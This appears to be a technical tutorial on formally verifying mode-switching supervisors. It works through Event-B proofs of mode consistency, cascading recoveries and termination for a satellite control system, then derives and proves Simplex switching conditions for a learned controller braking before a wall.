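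A module has an interface and a body. The interface lists the variables that callers may read, an invariant over those variables, and the operations that callers may use. Each operation has a precondition, which must hold when somebody calls it, and a postcondition, which holds when it returns. The Unit Manager's interface might look like this, with the prefix `u_` for its variables:

```
ToMode(m)      pre   u_err = FALSE ∧ (u_settled ∨ m < u_next)
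               post  u_prev′ = u_next ∧ u_next′ = m

RunStable      pre   u_err = FALSE ∧ u_settled
               post  u_err′ ∈ BOOL

RunNotStable   pre   u_err = FALSE ∧ ¬u_settled
               post  u_err′ ∈ BOOL, and either the modes stay as they are
                     or u_last′ = u_next ∧ u_prev′ = u_next

ResetError     pre   u_err = TRUE
               post  u_err′ = FALSE
```

Variables that a postcondition does not mention keep their values. `ToMode` sets a new target, and its precondition allows an upward move to start only from a stable state. `RunStable` and `RunNotStable` perform one cycle's work, and either may detect an error. Iliasov's 2010 paper on verifying mode consistency swaps the preconditions of these two operations in its interface figure, so `RunStable` would apply only to an unstable component. The figure in the other 2010 paper gives them correctly.

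The interface takes the set of modes and their order as parameters. The Mode Manager with its six modes, the Unit Manager with its own modes, and each hardware unit can therefore all use the same interface, which makes layers easy to add.

The proof work divides between the caller and the body. In the notation of Iliasov and colleagues, with `M_Inv` for the module's invariant and `M_Pre` for an operation's precondition, the main conditions are:

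```
caller:  Prec ∧ M_Inv  ⇒  M_Pre
body:    M_Pre  ⇒  G₁ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ
```

`Prec` is the condition under which the calling event occurs, so the caller must show that it never calls the operation in the wrong state. `G₁` to `Gₙ` are the guards of the events that implement the operation, so the body must respond to every legitimate call. The body must also terminate and establish the postcondition. Because the guards are on the right of the second formula, a module cannot meet its interface by forbidding behaviour, as the alarm example did when it added a guard to `switch`.

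The caller's condition is easy to lose. The extension gives a call its meaning by translating it into plain Event-B, and the translation moves the precondition and postcondition into the guard of the calling event. If nobody proved the caller's condition separately, a call in the wrong state would simply become an event that can't occur, and every remaining obligation would succeed. (The translation rule printed for a single call also drops the calling event's own guard. The rule for several calls keeps it, and is the one to copy.)

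A call is atomic, meaning its body runs to completion while everything else waits. A mode change that takes minutes therefore cannot be one call. `ToMode` only records the target, and `RunNotStable` then advances the change one cycle at a time.

### Tie the two layers together

The function `need` maps each global mode of the satellite to the local mode that the Unit Manager must reach. Different global modes must map to different local modes, or their entry conditions would overlap. A higher global mode also maps to a higher local mode. If several local modes can serve one global mode, a relation replaces the function, and the argument below changes only in notation.

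The Mode Manager's events now use the Unit Manager as follows.

| Event | Added guard | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| `Observe` | none | `RunStable` or `RunNotStable`, depending on `u_settled` |
| `Mode_Advance` | none | `ToMode(need(m))` |
| `Continuation` | `¬u_settled` | none |
| `Arrive` | `u_settled` | none |
| `Recovery` | none | `ResetError`, then `ToMode(need(m))` |
| `Recovery_Off` | none | `ResetError` |

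`Observe` also copies the Unit Manager's error flag into `error`. Four gluing invariants connect the layers:

```
glue1:  u_next = need(next)
glue2:  settled  ⇒  u_last = need(next) ∧ u_prev = need(next)
                    ∧ u_next = need(next)
glue3:  error = u_err
glue4:  u_settled  ∨  u_prev = need(prev)
```

Under `glue1`, the Unit Manager is always heading for the Mode Manager's target. `glue2` is mode consistency: once the Mode Manager has settled in a mode, the Unit Manager has settled in the matching one. `glue3` rules out an error recorded in only one layer. `glue4` concerns changes in progress, and together with `glue1` it implies that the two layers never move in opposite directions.

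The obligation `Arrive/glue2/INV` deserves a full proof, since `Arrive` is the moment when the Mode Manager declares that the satellite has reached its new mode. Leaving out hypotheses that play no part, it reads:

```
u_next = need(next),                            (glue1)
u_last = u_prev,  u_prev = u_next,              (guard)
last′ = next,  prev′ = next,  next′ = next      (action)
⊢
last′ = prev′ ∧ prev′ = next′
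   ⇒  u_last = need(next′) ∧ u_prev = need(next′) ∧ u_next = need(next′)
```

`Arrive` calls no operation, so the Unit Manager's variables keep their values and need no primes. Replace each primed variable in the goal by its value from the action. The left side of the implication becomes `next = next ∧ next = next`, which is true, so the right side has to be proved outright. It has three parts:

- `u_next = need(next)` is `glue1`.
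- `u_prev = need(next)` follows because the guard gives `u_prev = u_next`.
- `u_last = need(next)` follows because the guard gives `u_last = u_prev`.

That completes the proof, which needs both the added guard and `glue1`. Without the guard, the Mode Manager could report NOMINAL while the units were still configured for SAFE. Without `glue1`, the prover would have to consider a state in which the Unit Manager had settled in an old target. The machine never reaches such a state, but only `glue1` excludes it from the hypotheses.

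The caller's conditions use the same invariants. When `Recovery` calls `ToMode(need(m))`, the system may be in the middle of a change, so the precondition requires `need(m) < u_next`. This holds because `m < next`, higher modes need higher local modes, and `u_next = need(next)`. If the order were reversed in the guard of `Recovery`, this condition would fail.

### Continue down to the hardware

The Unit Manager's body repeats the pattern one level down, with the seven units in place of a single manager. For unit *k*, let `Need_k(l)` be the set of states that the unit may be in when the Unit Manager has settled in local mode *l*. The link is:

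```
u_settled ∧ u_last = l ∧ u_err = FALSE  ⇒  state_k ∈ Need_k(l)
```

It is a set because either copy of a unit will do. The condition `u_err = FALSE` is needed because hardware can fail at any moment, and a software invariant cannot prevent a sun sensor from failing. The formula holds only if the error flag is set in the same cycle that the fault occurs, so the proof assumes that every fault that matters is detected immediately.

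Spares raise a similar choice to fallbacks that take time to start. If the star tracker fails and its spare needs several cycles to warm up, the unit is outside its permitted states in the meantime. Either the Unit Manager reports an error and the satellite drops to a lower mode, or the designer adds "spare warming up" to the permitted states and the satellite stays in SCIENCE without a working star tracker for those cycles. The proof succeeds either way, but it guarantees less in the second case.

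The consistency of the whole satellite follows from these links without a separate proof. Suppose the Mode Manager has settled in mode *m* and there is no error. Then `glue2` implies that the Unit Manager has settled in `need(m)`, and `glue3` implies that it has no error. The link for unit *k* implies that the unit's state is in `Need_k(need(m))`. The global property is the conjunction of the links between neighbouring layers, and a further layer adds one more set of links.

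Layers reduce the work because an event of the star tracker has to preserve only the star tracker's link, whereas in the flat model every event of every component has to preserve formulas that cover the whole system. If an engineer replaces the tracker with another that has the same interface, the proofs about the Mode Manager remain valid.

The argument depends on a strict hierarchy, in which each component has one manager and takes commands only from it. If the Mode Manager could also fire the thruster directly, its events could break a link two layers down. Some requirements involve more than one unit, such as a rule that the thruster never fires while the instrument's cover is open. If both units have the same manager, the rule belongs in that manager's invariant. Otherwise it needs an invariant over several modules, which chaining the links between neighbouring layers doesn't provide.

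### How much work such a proof takes

Bosch's model of the system that stops a car's engine at red lights, built in the same research project, gives some idea of the effort. Romanovsky and Jones report that 425 of its 4,215 proof obligations (about 10 per cent) needed interactive proofs, in which a person guides the prover. Of those, 400 took less than a minute each, 12 took less than an hour, and 13 took longer. A dozen hard proofs can be enough to make a project late. Writing the model took about 45 days, excluding proofs.

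The archive of the abandoned satellite model takes up 6 megabytes. The successful model, which Iliasov, Laibinis and Troubitsyna (2010) deposited as *An Event-B model of the Attitude and Orbit Control System*, takes up 239 kilobytes. The layers don't explain the whole difference, because the second team modelled a modified system at a higher level of abstraction, while the first had copied an Ada program statement by statement. Space Systems Finland calls the later models "inspired by" its system. The original requirements were generalised from the company's work on GOCE, an earlier European satellite, so neither model describes the software of one particular spacecraft. The case study is good evidence that a team can prove mode consistency for a realistic mode logic with several layers, but weaker evidence of how much effort the same proof would take on flight software.

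The company's assessment was mixed. When it rebuilt part of the BepiColombo model with modules in August and September 2010, the result met all of its goals except possibly a reasonable proof effort, though that effort was an improvement on some earlier attempts. During interactive proofs, the user still had to read the translated form of each call instead of the call itself. The engineers also found that Rodin ran short of memory on medium-sized models, and that proofs that had once succeeded automatically could later fail to. The company had not used Event-B outside the research project.

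One of their complaints, about soundness, was that Rodin did not check whether a model's axioms are consistent. Anything can be proved from contradictory axioms, so even a careful user could produce many valid proofs that apply to no possible system. The user might not notice, because no single proof need use the contradictory axioms together. The usual protection, which a reviewer should ask to see, is one concrete set of values for the constants that satisfies all the axioms. The model checker ProB can search for such a set, although the engineers found this difficult for their more detailed machines.

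### Proof or model checking

A model checker explores the states of a model automatically and returns a counterexample if it finds a violation. Iliasov and colleagues wrote in 2010 that scalable ways to verify complex mode transitions were still lacking, and they presented refinement in Event-B as one. Others soon applied model checkers to the same kind of system, and their results show how much model checking can handle.

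Gan and colleagues modelled the satellite's Ada code by hand for the checker NuSMV, procedure by procedure, to check an existing implementation, which the Event-B development never attempted. To keep the number of states manageable, they reduced a timer that triggers something at 100 to three abstract states (below 100, exactly 100, above 100) and let an increment from the lowest state either stay there or move on. This gives the model more behaviours than the code has, so anything proved of the model also holds for the timer in the code. The extra behaviours could cause false alarms, but none appeared.

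The other simplification, which matters more here, is that Gan and colleagues modelled only the scientific instrument in detail and reduced each of the other six units to a flag that could signal an error at any time. This is enough to check their properties, which describe whether the Mode Manager responds to errors with the right transition. But a unit that consists of an error flag has no configuration, so the model cannot express that the star tracker's state agrees with the satellite's mode. This work therefore does not show that a model checker can verify mode consistency across all the units.

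Model checking works better for some other properties. *MDM* (2012), a modelling framework for periodic control systems, was tested on two spacecraft control systems. Engineers supplied 12 properties, and the checks revealed two defects. One property was that the system eventually reaches a stable state and remains there, and another was that it eventually enters one of three modes and then stays within those three. The layered proof above does not establish such properties, because `Continuation` may repeat forever without violating any invariant.

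Space Systems Finland later found a case where both approaches failed. It designed a version of the control system distributed over several computers, with a protocol to keep their modes synchronised, but could not prove the protocol's invariants in Rodin. ProB could check three modes and two computers, and exposed several mistakes in the Event-B description, but it ran out of memory with three computers. The engineers then ran NuSMV on several processors for several weeks, looking for violations within a limited number of steps, and found none. Romanovsky and Jones record this as evidence short of a proof. The result also would not extend to a fourth computer, as a proof for an arbitrary number of computers would.

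Whether a model checker can replace the proof depends largely on the size of the supervisor. Three mode variables with six values each have 216 combinations. Two managers with these variables have 46,656, and adding seven units with two copies each, where each copy is on or off, brings the total to about 764 million, without any timers. The supervisor from the invented pendulum table has only three modes, so its three mode variables have 27 combinations. With 12 combinations of component states and the two flags `error` and `observed`, it has 27 × 12 × 4 = 1,296 states, and a model checker can visit them all in moments.

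For a supervisor of that size, exhaustive checking gives the same guarantee about the model as the proof, with much less work. Proof is worth the effort when there are several layers, when components will be exchanged, or when the number of components isn't fixed. Even then, it makes sense to run a checker on a small instance first. Space Systems Finland found a deadlock that way in an early BepiColombo model, before putting effort into proofs about it.

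## Prove that failures during a mode change leave the system consistent

The `Recovery` event can occur during an earlier mode change, in which case it abandons the current target and sets a lower one. This is called a cascading mode transition, or cascade. Cascades happen when a mode change is slow enough for something else to fail before it finishes, and the system responds to that failure with another mode change.

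Satellites meet both conditions. *Timed Formal Model and Verification of Satellite FDIR in Early Design Phase* (Albore, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2018) models a control system whose star tracker takes 30 minutes to start and whose thrusters take 5 to 10. (FDIR stands for failure detection, isolation and recovery.) *DEPLOY Work Package 3 Attitude and Orbit Control System Software Requirements Document* (Varpaaniemi, 2010) gives the durations in control cycles for the satellite system of the previous section. Switching a unit off takes three or four cycles. Switching it on can take longer, but after a fixed number of cycles the software stops trying and treats the attempt as an error, so a slow unit can interrupt a mode change just as a broken one can.

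Hardware can't always reverse a transition partway through. The GPS receiver in this design has a coarse and a fine setting, and once it has begun the final step to the fine one, only a command to switch off can interrupt it. After `ToMode` has recorded a lower target, the body of the Unit Manager still has to bring the units to that target from whatever intermediate state they are in. If a unit fails outside a mode change, its spare goes to the state the failed copy was in, but during a mode change the spare goes to the state the target mode requires.

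### One cascade, step by step

Suppose the satellite is at rest in SCIENCE. A unit fails and `Recovery` chooses SAFE. Before the satellite reaches SAFE, a second unit fails and `Recovery` chooses STANDBY. The table shows the three mode variables of each manager. In the last column, each mode name stands for the matching local mode, so SCIENCE means `need(SCIENCE)`.

| What has happened | `last`, `prev`, `next` | `u_last`, `u_prev`, `u_next` |
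|---|---|---|
| At rest | SCIENCE, SCIENCE, SCIENCE | SCIENCE, SCIENCE, SCIENCE |
| First failure, new target SAFE | SCIENCE, SCIENCE, SAFE | SCIENCE, SCIENCE, SAFE |
| Second failure, new target STANDBY | SCIENCE, SAFE, STANDBY | SCIENCE, SAFE, STANDBY |
| The units arrive | SCIENCE, SAFE, STANDBY | STANDBY, STANDBY, STANDBY |
| `Arrive` occurs | STANDBY, STANDBY, STANDBY | STANDBY, STANDBY, STANDBY |

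All four gluing invariants hold in every row. The two targets match throughout, as `glue1` requires. The Mode Manager is settled only in the first and last rows, where the Unit Manager is settled in the matching mode, so `glue2` holds. `Observe` sets both error flags together and `Recovery` clears both, which preserves `glue3`. `glue4` holds because the previous targets match in the second and third rows and the Unit Manager is settled in the others. The precondition of `ToMode` holds at the second failure because STANDBY is below SAFE.

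A table covers one run, whereas the proof covers them all. For `Recovery` it takes four lines:

```
glue1:  u_next′ = need(m) = need(next′)
glue2:  next′ = m < next = prev′, so the Mode Manager is not settled
glue3:  error′ = FALSE = u_err′
glue4:  u_prev′ = u_next = need(next) = need(prev′)
```

The fourth line uses `glue1` as a hypothesis about the state before the event. None of the lines refers to `last` or the number of earlier failures, so the same argument works for every failure.

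Listing the cascades instead would be impractical, because from SCIENCE there are 31 possible sequences of falling targets, 26 of them with two or more failures, and any number of cycles can pass between one failure and the next. Six events and four invariants give only 24 obligations, plus those for the initial state. These obligations also cover cases that a tester might forget, such as a unit failing in the same cycle that the satellite reaches SAFE. The Unit Manager then has SAFE as its last mode while the Mode Manager still has SCIENCE. This violates no invariant, because `glue2` requires the two to agree only when the Mode Manager is settled.

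### When two modes have no order between them

The six global modes form a single line from OFF to SCIENCE, but local modes don't have to. For example, the satellite's Unit Manager has modes NAV_EARTH and NAV_SUN, neither of which is less capable than the other, and a mode NAV_ADV that is more capable than both.

Suppose the Unit Manager last reached NAV_EARTH and is on its way to NAV_ADV when the Mode Manager tells it to go to NAV_SUN:

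```
before:  u_last = NAV_EARTH,  u_prev = NAV_EARTH,  u_next = NAV_ADV
after:   u_last = NAV_EARTH,  u_prev = NAV_ADV,    u_next = NAV_SUN
```

The precondition printed for `ToMode` in the 2010 conference papers permits this call. So does the simplified version given earlier, since no error is outstanding and NAV_SUN is below NAV_ADV. But the printed interface also has an invariant that the last mode and the target must be comparable, and after the call they are not. To preserve the invariant, one would have to prove:

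```
u_last < u_next,  m < u_next   ⊢   u_last ≤ m ∨ m ≤ u_last
```

This is false in general, because two modes below a third need not be comparable. The goal always holds when the modes are totally ordered, so trying the interface on the six global modes would not reveal the problem. Using the function `need` would not reveal it either, because `need` maps totally ordered global modes to totally ordered local modes. The problem appears when one global mode can use either of two local modes and a relation replaces the function. Making that replacement therefore takes more than a change of notation.

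The missing precondition is the goal itself:

```
ToMode(m)   additional pre:   u_last ≤ m ∨ m ≤ u_last
```

This check covers only the printed excerpts. The complete model, or the later journal version by Iliasov and colleagues, may contain the condition.

With the added precondition, the proof of the caller must show that it never makes such a request. The caller always has a legal alternative, because the lowest local mode is comparable with every other. The satellite can drop to that mode, settle there and then climb to NAV_SUN, though it would go without navigation for longer. Alternatively, the designer could remove the invariant. The move to NAV_SUN would then count as decreasing, even though it might switch on a sensor that is still off, and no other part of the proof could assume that a decreasing change only switches things off. The designer of a drone with two fallbacks, "land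 here" and "return to base", would face the same choice.

Every component that uses a generic interface inherits its gaps and any repairs to them. This is a good reason to develop fault tolerance as reusable refinement steps, as Lopatkin proposes. His library has patterns for stopping safely, for recording a component's error state and for the phases of a control cycle, along with a template for graceful degradation. In his model of the satellite system, the first refinement introduces the safe stop, so every later refinement must preserve it. The next two add functional detail, and the fault tolerance of individual components comes after them. Lopatkin concludes that the method reduces modelling effort, but his evidence is two case studies that he carried out himself.

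### Show that the change ends

The proofs so far don't rule out `Continuation` repeating forever, so a mode change may never finish. The Unit Manager's interface also allows this, because `RunNotStable` may leave the modes unchanged.

Event-B deals with termination through a variant, an expression *V(v)* whose value is a natural number. The modeller marks certain events as convergent, and each of these must satisfy two further obligations:

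```
I(v), G(x, v)                ⊢  V(v) ∈ ℕ
I(v), G(x, v), Q(x, v, v′)   ⊢  V(v′) < V(v)
```

A natural number cannot decrease forever, so convergent events cannot keep occurring forever by themselves. Other events can be marked as anticipated, which means they must not increase the variant.

For recoveries, the variant can be the rank of the target, from 0 for OFF to 5 for SCIENCE. Each `Recovery` lowers it by at least one. `Observe`, `Continuation` and `Arrive` can also be marked as anticipated, because they do not change the target. Without this step the proof would show little, since `Observe` must occur between any two recoveries. At most five recoveries can then occur starting from SCIENCE, unless an upward move comes between them.

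`Recovery_Off` is an exception because it keeps the target at OFF and can repeat without limit. Recoveries that replace a unit and keep the mode also need separate treatment. Under Varpaaniemi's requirements, a unit that has moved to its spare cannot return to the first copy until the software reboots, so seven units allow at most seven replacements before a reboot. If each recovery either lowers the target or uses up a spare, the rank plus the number of unused spares is a suitable variant, and at most 12 recoveries can occur without an upward move or a reboot.

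Bounding the number of recoveries does not stop `Continuation` from repeating. For that, the model needs a countdown, which corresponds to the limit that Varpaaniemi's requirements place on switching a unit on. Let `left` be the number of cycles remaining. `Mode_Advance` and `Recovery` set it to a constant *N*. `Continuation` requires it to be positive and subtracts one. The variant becomes:

```
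rank(next) × (N + 1) + left
```

`Recovery` lowers the first term by at least *N* + 1 and raises the second by at most *N*, so the total falls. In the worst case, the system tries all five lower modes as it descends from SCIENCE, and each mode takes *N* cycles of waiting plus one to act. The descent therefore ends within 5(*N* + 1) cycles of the first recovery, or 55 cycles if *N* is 10.

This result holds under two conditions. First, the Unit Manager must report an error if the countdown reaches zero and the units have not arrived. Otherwise neither `Continuation` nor `Recovery` can occur and the supervisor stops, which the deadlock-freeness obligation would reveal. Second, the descent to OFF must succeed within its own *N* cycles, because there is no lower mode to try. The requirements allow at most four cycles for switching a unit off, but they also state that the software cannot properly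 check whether power-off worked and must sometimes repeat it.

### From cycles to minutes

A bound of 55 cycles gives a bound in seconds only if each cycle runs on schedule. Event-B has no built-in notion of time, so proving that a deadline is met requires either clock variables in the model or a separate analysis.

Albore and colleagues used a separate analysis, modelling recovery with automata whose transitions carry time intervals, such as 5 to 10 minutes for starting a thruster, and checking the model with a model checker that handles real time. To check a deadline, they added an observer that raises an error if the satellite has not reached Collision Avoidance mode within a given number of minutes of activating its surveillance function.

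The deadline check finished only for models with one kind of thruster. It took 640 seconds when all failures were permanent. When failures could also be temporary, so that equipment could restart and fail again, it took 44 minutes and 54 seconds, just under the 45-minute limit. With two kinds of thruster, the tool could still explore all of the roughly 4 million states to check untimed properties, but with three it produced no result. The checks found no errors, which Albore and colleagues attribute to the model already being correct. The study is therefore better evidence of the model size the tool can handle than of its ability to find faults.

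A timed checker can bound how long one mode change takes in a small model, and a variant can then limit how many changes can occur in a row. Whether the machine can safely tolerate the resulting delay depends on its physics.

### Climbing and falling forever

The limit of five recoveries applies only between upward moves, so under the satellite's priority list for SAFE, a persistent fault that appears only during the climb to NOMINAL would send the satellite back to SAFE and up again indefinitely. This would happen even though each step would preserve the invariants and each mode change would end on time.

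If the fault is in a unit, the rule about spares eventually breaks the loop, since the first failure uses up the spare and the second leaves none. A fault that the software cannot trace to a unit uses up nothing. A general remedy is to limit the number of upward moves. Let `tries` start at *K*, let each upward move require a positive value and subtract one, and let only a human operator restore it. A suitable variant is:

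```
6 × tries + rank(next)
```

An upward move lowers the first term by six and raises the second by at most five. Starting from SCIENCE, the satellite can therefore make at most *K* upward moves and 5(*K* + 1) recoveries before an operator intervenes.

This reduces availability, because a run of harmless disturbances can leave the machine in a degraded mode until somebody resets it. In a Simplex architecture, the equivalent loop occurs when a supervisor repeatedly returns control to a network that keeps failing. The pendulum's separate thresholds for taking control away and giving it back slow this loop but don't limit how many times it repeats.

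### When components lose contact

A supervisor's command to enter a safer mode may never reach the component. Tarasyuk, Pereverzeva and Troubitsyna address this problem in *An Experiment in Modeling Satellite Flight Formation in Event-B*, using the leader and follower satellites introduced earlier. The formation has four modes. In STACK the satellites are still joined, and in OPERATIONAL and PARKING they fly in formation. In MANUAL, the safest mode, they follow predefined orbits and make no other manoeuvres. If the link between the satellites fails, each enters MANUAL without waiting for the other.

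This works because MANUAL requires no agreement. Likewise, to act, the pendulum's supervisor and fallback need only detect that the network has stopped responding. A fallback that needed a reply from the failed side could not take over.

The satellites detect a lost link with timers, which is possible because they communicate on a fixed schedule. In the Event-B model, a special message called `LOST` represents an expired timer:

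```
ModeCommunicationLink  =
    any msg
    when modeOutgoing ≠ ∅ ∧ msg ∈ modeOutgoing ∪ {LOST}
    then modeOutgoing := ∅,
         modeIncoming := {msg},
         modeDeliveryReport := {msg} end
```

Here `modeOutgoing` holds the leader's order, `modeIncoming` holds what the follower receives, and `modeDeliveryReport` holds the delivery report the leader receives. The event gives both satellites the same message in one step, which assumes that either both detect that the order arrived or both detect that the link failed.

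A real link can deliver the order and then lose the acknowledgement. Suppose both satellites are in OPERATIONAL and the leader orders PARKING. The follower receives the order and enters PARKING. The leader receives no acknowledgement, times out, and enters MANUAL. Both satellites now have OPERATIONAL as their previous mode, so neither satellite's current mode is the other's previous mode. This violates the invariant that the two are never more than one transition apart.

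The follower's own timer should expire soon afterwards and send it to MANUAL too. The formation would then be in its safest mode, but the proof does not cover the interval before that. For a supervisor that reaches its controllers over a network, a reviewer should check whether the model lets one side receive a message without the other knowing. Removing the assumption is likely to be hard, since even with it Tarasyuk and colleagues found that the proof took significant effort and had to add many invariants.

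### When the fallback itself fails

All of these arguments assume that the lowest mode is reachable. One of the two Proba-3 satellites, the European Space Agency (ESA) pair that inspired the formation-flying model, recently failed to reach its safe mode. ESA's *Where is Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026) describes an anomaly over the weekend of 14–15 February 2026 in which a chain reaction made the Coronagraph spacecraft gradually lose its orientation and prevented it from entering safe mode. Its solar panel no longer faced the Sun, the battery drained, and the spacecraft fell into a survival mode in which it sends no data. It also drifted away from its partner. The two were about 4 km apart at the time and were not flying in formation.

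Ground control regained contact after more than a month and found the spacecraft stable in safe mode, according to ESA's *Proba-3’s Coronagraph is alive!* (2026). The team later fixed the root cause in the software, repeated the operation that had triggered the chain reaction, and resumed formation flying, as ESA's *We’re back* reports.

These accounts don't describe the mode logic, so we can't tell from them whether a proof would have exposed the fault. Unlike MANUAL, ESA's safe mode applies to a single spacecraft rather than a formation. Still, the incident shows a kind of failure that the model cannot express, in which a satellite tries to enter its safest mode and fails. In the model, a satellite enters MANUAL in one atomic event, so an attempt cannot fail.

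To represent such a failure, the modeller can split entry into the lowest mode into a beginning and an end, and add an event in which the attempt fails. The model then needs another state, FAILED, for which the design has no further response. Proving that the machine never enters FAILED is usually impossible. What can be proved is an invariant that limits how it gets there, for example:

```
mode = FAILED  ⇒  fallback_broken = TRUE ∧ spare_broken = TRUE
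```

The safety case can then state which combination of failures defeats the design. Event-B can also help find such limits. In *A Case Study in Refinement-Based Modelling of a Resilient Control System*, Prokhorova, Troubitsyna and Laibinis (2013) used a formal development to identify which restrictions on component changes keep the system controllable.

Event-B events have no probabilities, so an Event-B proof cannot show how likely the fatal combination is. *Formal Development of Resilient Distributed Systems* (Pereverzeva, 2015) combines Event-B proofs with probabilistic model checking and simulation to compare ways of reconfiguring a system after failures. With a learned controller, the likelihood also depends on how often the network triggers the fallback. A fallback that fails once in a thousand attempts is much more dangerous if it engages every hour than if it engages once a year.

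## Work out when to switch and when to switch back

The switching condition is a test on the measured state that determines whether the learned controller may keep control until the next check. It affects both how often the fallback engages and whether the fallback can still save the machine when it does. In the alarm example, the event `raise` represented this test, and the model put no limit on how late it could occur. Finding that limit requires physics, and the example of a vehicle driving towards a wall is enough to show every step.

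### Derive the condition

The vehicle moves along a straight line. Its position is *x*, its speed is *v*, and the wall is at *W*. The learned controller can issue any command, but the vehicle cannot accelerate at more than *A* or reverse. The fallback brakes at a constant rate *B* until the vehicle stops. Every *T* seconds, the supervisor measures the state and chooses which controller drives until the next check.

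Braking from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*B*), so the recoverable set contains exactly the states in which the vehicle can still stop in time:

```
R:   x + v²/(2B)  ≤  W
```

It is tempting to use R as the switching condition. But a learned controller that passes the check keeps control for another *T* seconds. At worst it accelerates at *A* throughout, which takes the vehicle *vT* + *AT*²/2 further and raises its speed to *v* + *AT*. The vehicle must still be able to stop from there:

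```
M:   x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)  ≤  W
```

Multiplying out the square gives an equivalent form that separates the two parts of the requirement:

```
M:   x + v²/(2B) + (1 + A/B)(vT + AT²/2)  ≤  W
```

The first two terms are R again. The third is the price of checking only every *T* seconds.

With *A* = 2 m/s², *B* = 4 m/s², *T* = 0.5 s and a speed of 10 m/s, M requires 20.375 m between the vehicle and the wall, while R requires only 12.5 m. If the supervisor uses R and the vehicle is 13 m away, the check passes and the learned controller accelerates. Half a second later, the vehicle is moving at 11 m/s and is 7.75 m from the wall, but it needs 15.125 m to stop. Even though the fallback works perfectly and brakes fully, the vehicle hits the wall at about 7.7 m/s.

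Checking more often shortens the distance that M requires, to 14.015 m with *T* = 0.1 s. But *T* has to cover the delay from one measurement until the brakes respond to the next, including the time needed to compute and to build up braking force. A fallback that needs preparation lengthens this delay. If it can take up to a second to become ready, as in the `CHANGING` stage of the small supervisor, the learned controller may drive for 1.5 seconds after its last successful check, and the required distance grows to 38.375 m.

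### Prove that the vehicle stays recoverable

The claim is that if R holds at the start and the supervisor uses M, then R holds at every moment, including between checks.

Suppose M holds at a check, so the learned controller drives. After *t* seconds, with *t* ≤ *T*, its speed is at most *v* + *At* and its position at most *x* + *vt* + *At*²/2. Speed is never negative, so a bound on the speed is also a bound on its square, and the left side of R is at most

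```
x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B)
```

This expression grows with *t*, and at *t* = *T* it is the left side of M. It therefore never exceeds *W*.

Now suppose M fails, so the fallback brakes. While the vehicle is moving, the left side of R changes at the rate

```
v + (2v · (−B))/(2B)  =  v − v  =  0
```

so it stays constant, and once the vehicle has stopped nothing changes at all. R held when braking began, so it continues to hold. Since *v*²/(2*B*) is never negative, R implies *x* ≤ *W*, and the vehicle never passes the wall.

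The proof uses nothing about the network except the limit *A*. It also assumes that checks are never late, that the measurements are exact (a later section drops this assumption), and that the brakes always deliver at least *B*. The last assumption needs the most care because *B* has to be the weakest braking the vehicle will ever get, so if *B* was chosen for dry asphalt, the proof doesn't apply on ice.

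Most machines have no such formula, but the same method applies. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) defines the recoverable set as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves under the fallback. If the machine's behaviour is deterministic, the supervisor can simulate one period under the proposed command and test whether the result is still in the set. If the behaviour isn't deterministic, the supervisor can compute a region that contains every possible result and test whether the whole region is in the set. A method that needs less computation is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one period, and to let the learned controller operate only inside the smaller set.

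### NASA's proof rule

The argument about the wall has a general shape, which NASA researchers turned into a theorem that a machine has checked. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, published in 2024, work in PVS, an interactive theorem prover, with an add-on for hybrid programs, which mix ordinary program steps with differential equations. Their model of a Simplex architecture is one line long:

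```
( (?M ; m(α))  ∪  (?¬M ; β) )*
```

Here α is the machine under the learned controller and β is the machine under the fallback. `?M` lets a run continue only if M is true, `;` means "then", `∪` is a choice and `*` means "repeat any number of times". The monitored program `m(α)` runs α in stretches of at most *T* seconds and tests M at the start of each.

In the rule below, `[p] S` means that S holds at the end of every run of the program `p`. S is the safety property, Γ describes the starting state, and G, which the designer chooses, describes the states in which the fallback may take over. The labels on the left are not in the original.

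```
start:      Γ  ⊢  S ∧ (M ∨ G)
learned:    S  ⊢  [m(α)] (S ∧ (M ∨ G))
fallback:   G  ⊢  [β*] S
------------------------------------------------
            Γ  ⊢  [ ((?M ; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M ; β))* ] S
```

Proving the three premises above the line establishes the conclusion below it. With the rule as printed, the natural choice of S for the vehicle, "*x* ≤ *W*", fails. The premise for the learned controller assumes only S, and `m(α)` may run zero times, so S alone must imply M ∨ G. A vehicle one metre from the wall at 30 m/s satisfies *x* ≤ *W* but neither M nor any G from which the brakes could stop it in time. The remedy, familiar to Event-B users, is to strengthen the invariant. With both S and G equal to R, the premises become the following.

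| Premise | What it means for the vehicle | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| start | a vehicle at rest at *x* = 0 satisfies R | the wall is not behind the vehicle |
| learned | from any state in R, driving with checks ends in R | the half of the proof in which M holds |
| fallback | from any state in R, braking for any length of time ends in R | the half of the proof in which the fallback brakes |

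`[p] S` is true of a program that has no complete runs, just as an Event-B obligation is true of an event whose guard is never satisfied. A reviewer should therefore check whether the model of the fallback contains a test that always fails, because the fallback premise would then hold without showing anything about how the fallback behaves.

Slagel and colleagues illustrate the rule with their own example of a braking vehicle, in which the learned controller can be any acceleration function with an upper bound. They report that they discovered the limit on the time between checks while attempting the proof. A companion paper by Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, uses three drone examples to show how that limit applies in other designs.

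In one example, two drones fly towards each other and the fallback moves one of them sideways. If the drones must stay a distance *D* apart and the sideways acceleration is *A*, moving clear takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds. With a separation of 50 m, an acceleration of 4 m/s² and a top speed of 15 m/s for each drone (invented numbers), moving clear takes 5 seconds and the drones approach each other at up to 30 m/s. With one check per second, the fallback has to start while the drones are at least 50 + 30 × (5 + 1) = 230 m apart. In another example, an aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace, and the fallback turns it back to the centre. The designer needs a ring around the region where the learned controller may fly, as wide as the distance the aircraft can cover between checks plus twice its largest turning radius.

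In the remaining example, one drone follows another, and the printed switching condition needs rederiving before use. Multiplied out, it requires a gap of *D* + Δ²/(2*A*) − *AT*²/2, where Δ is the greatest possible difference in speed. This gap shrinks as *T*, the time between checks, grows, but the delay should instead add Δ*T* to the gap. A quick test for any switching condition is that the required margin must not fall as *T* increases.

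### Return control without chattering

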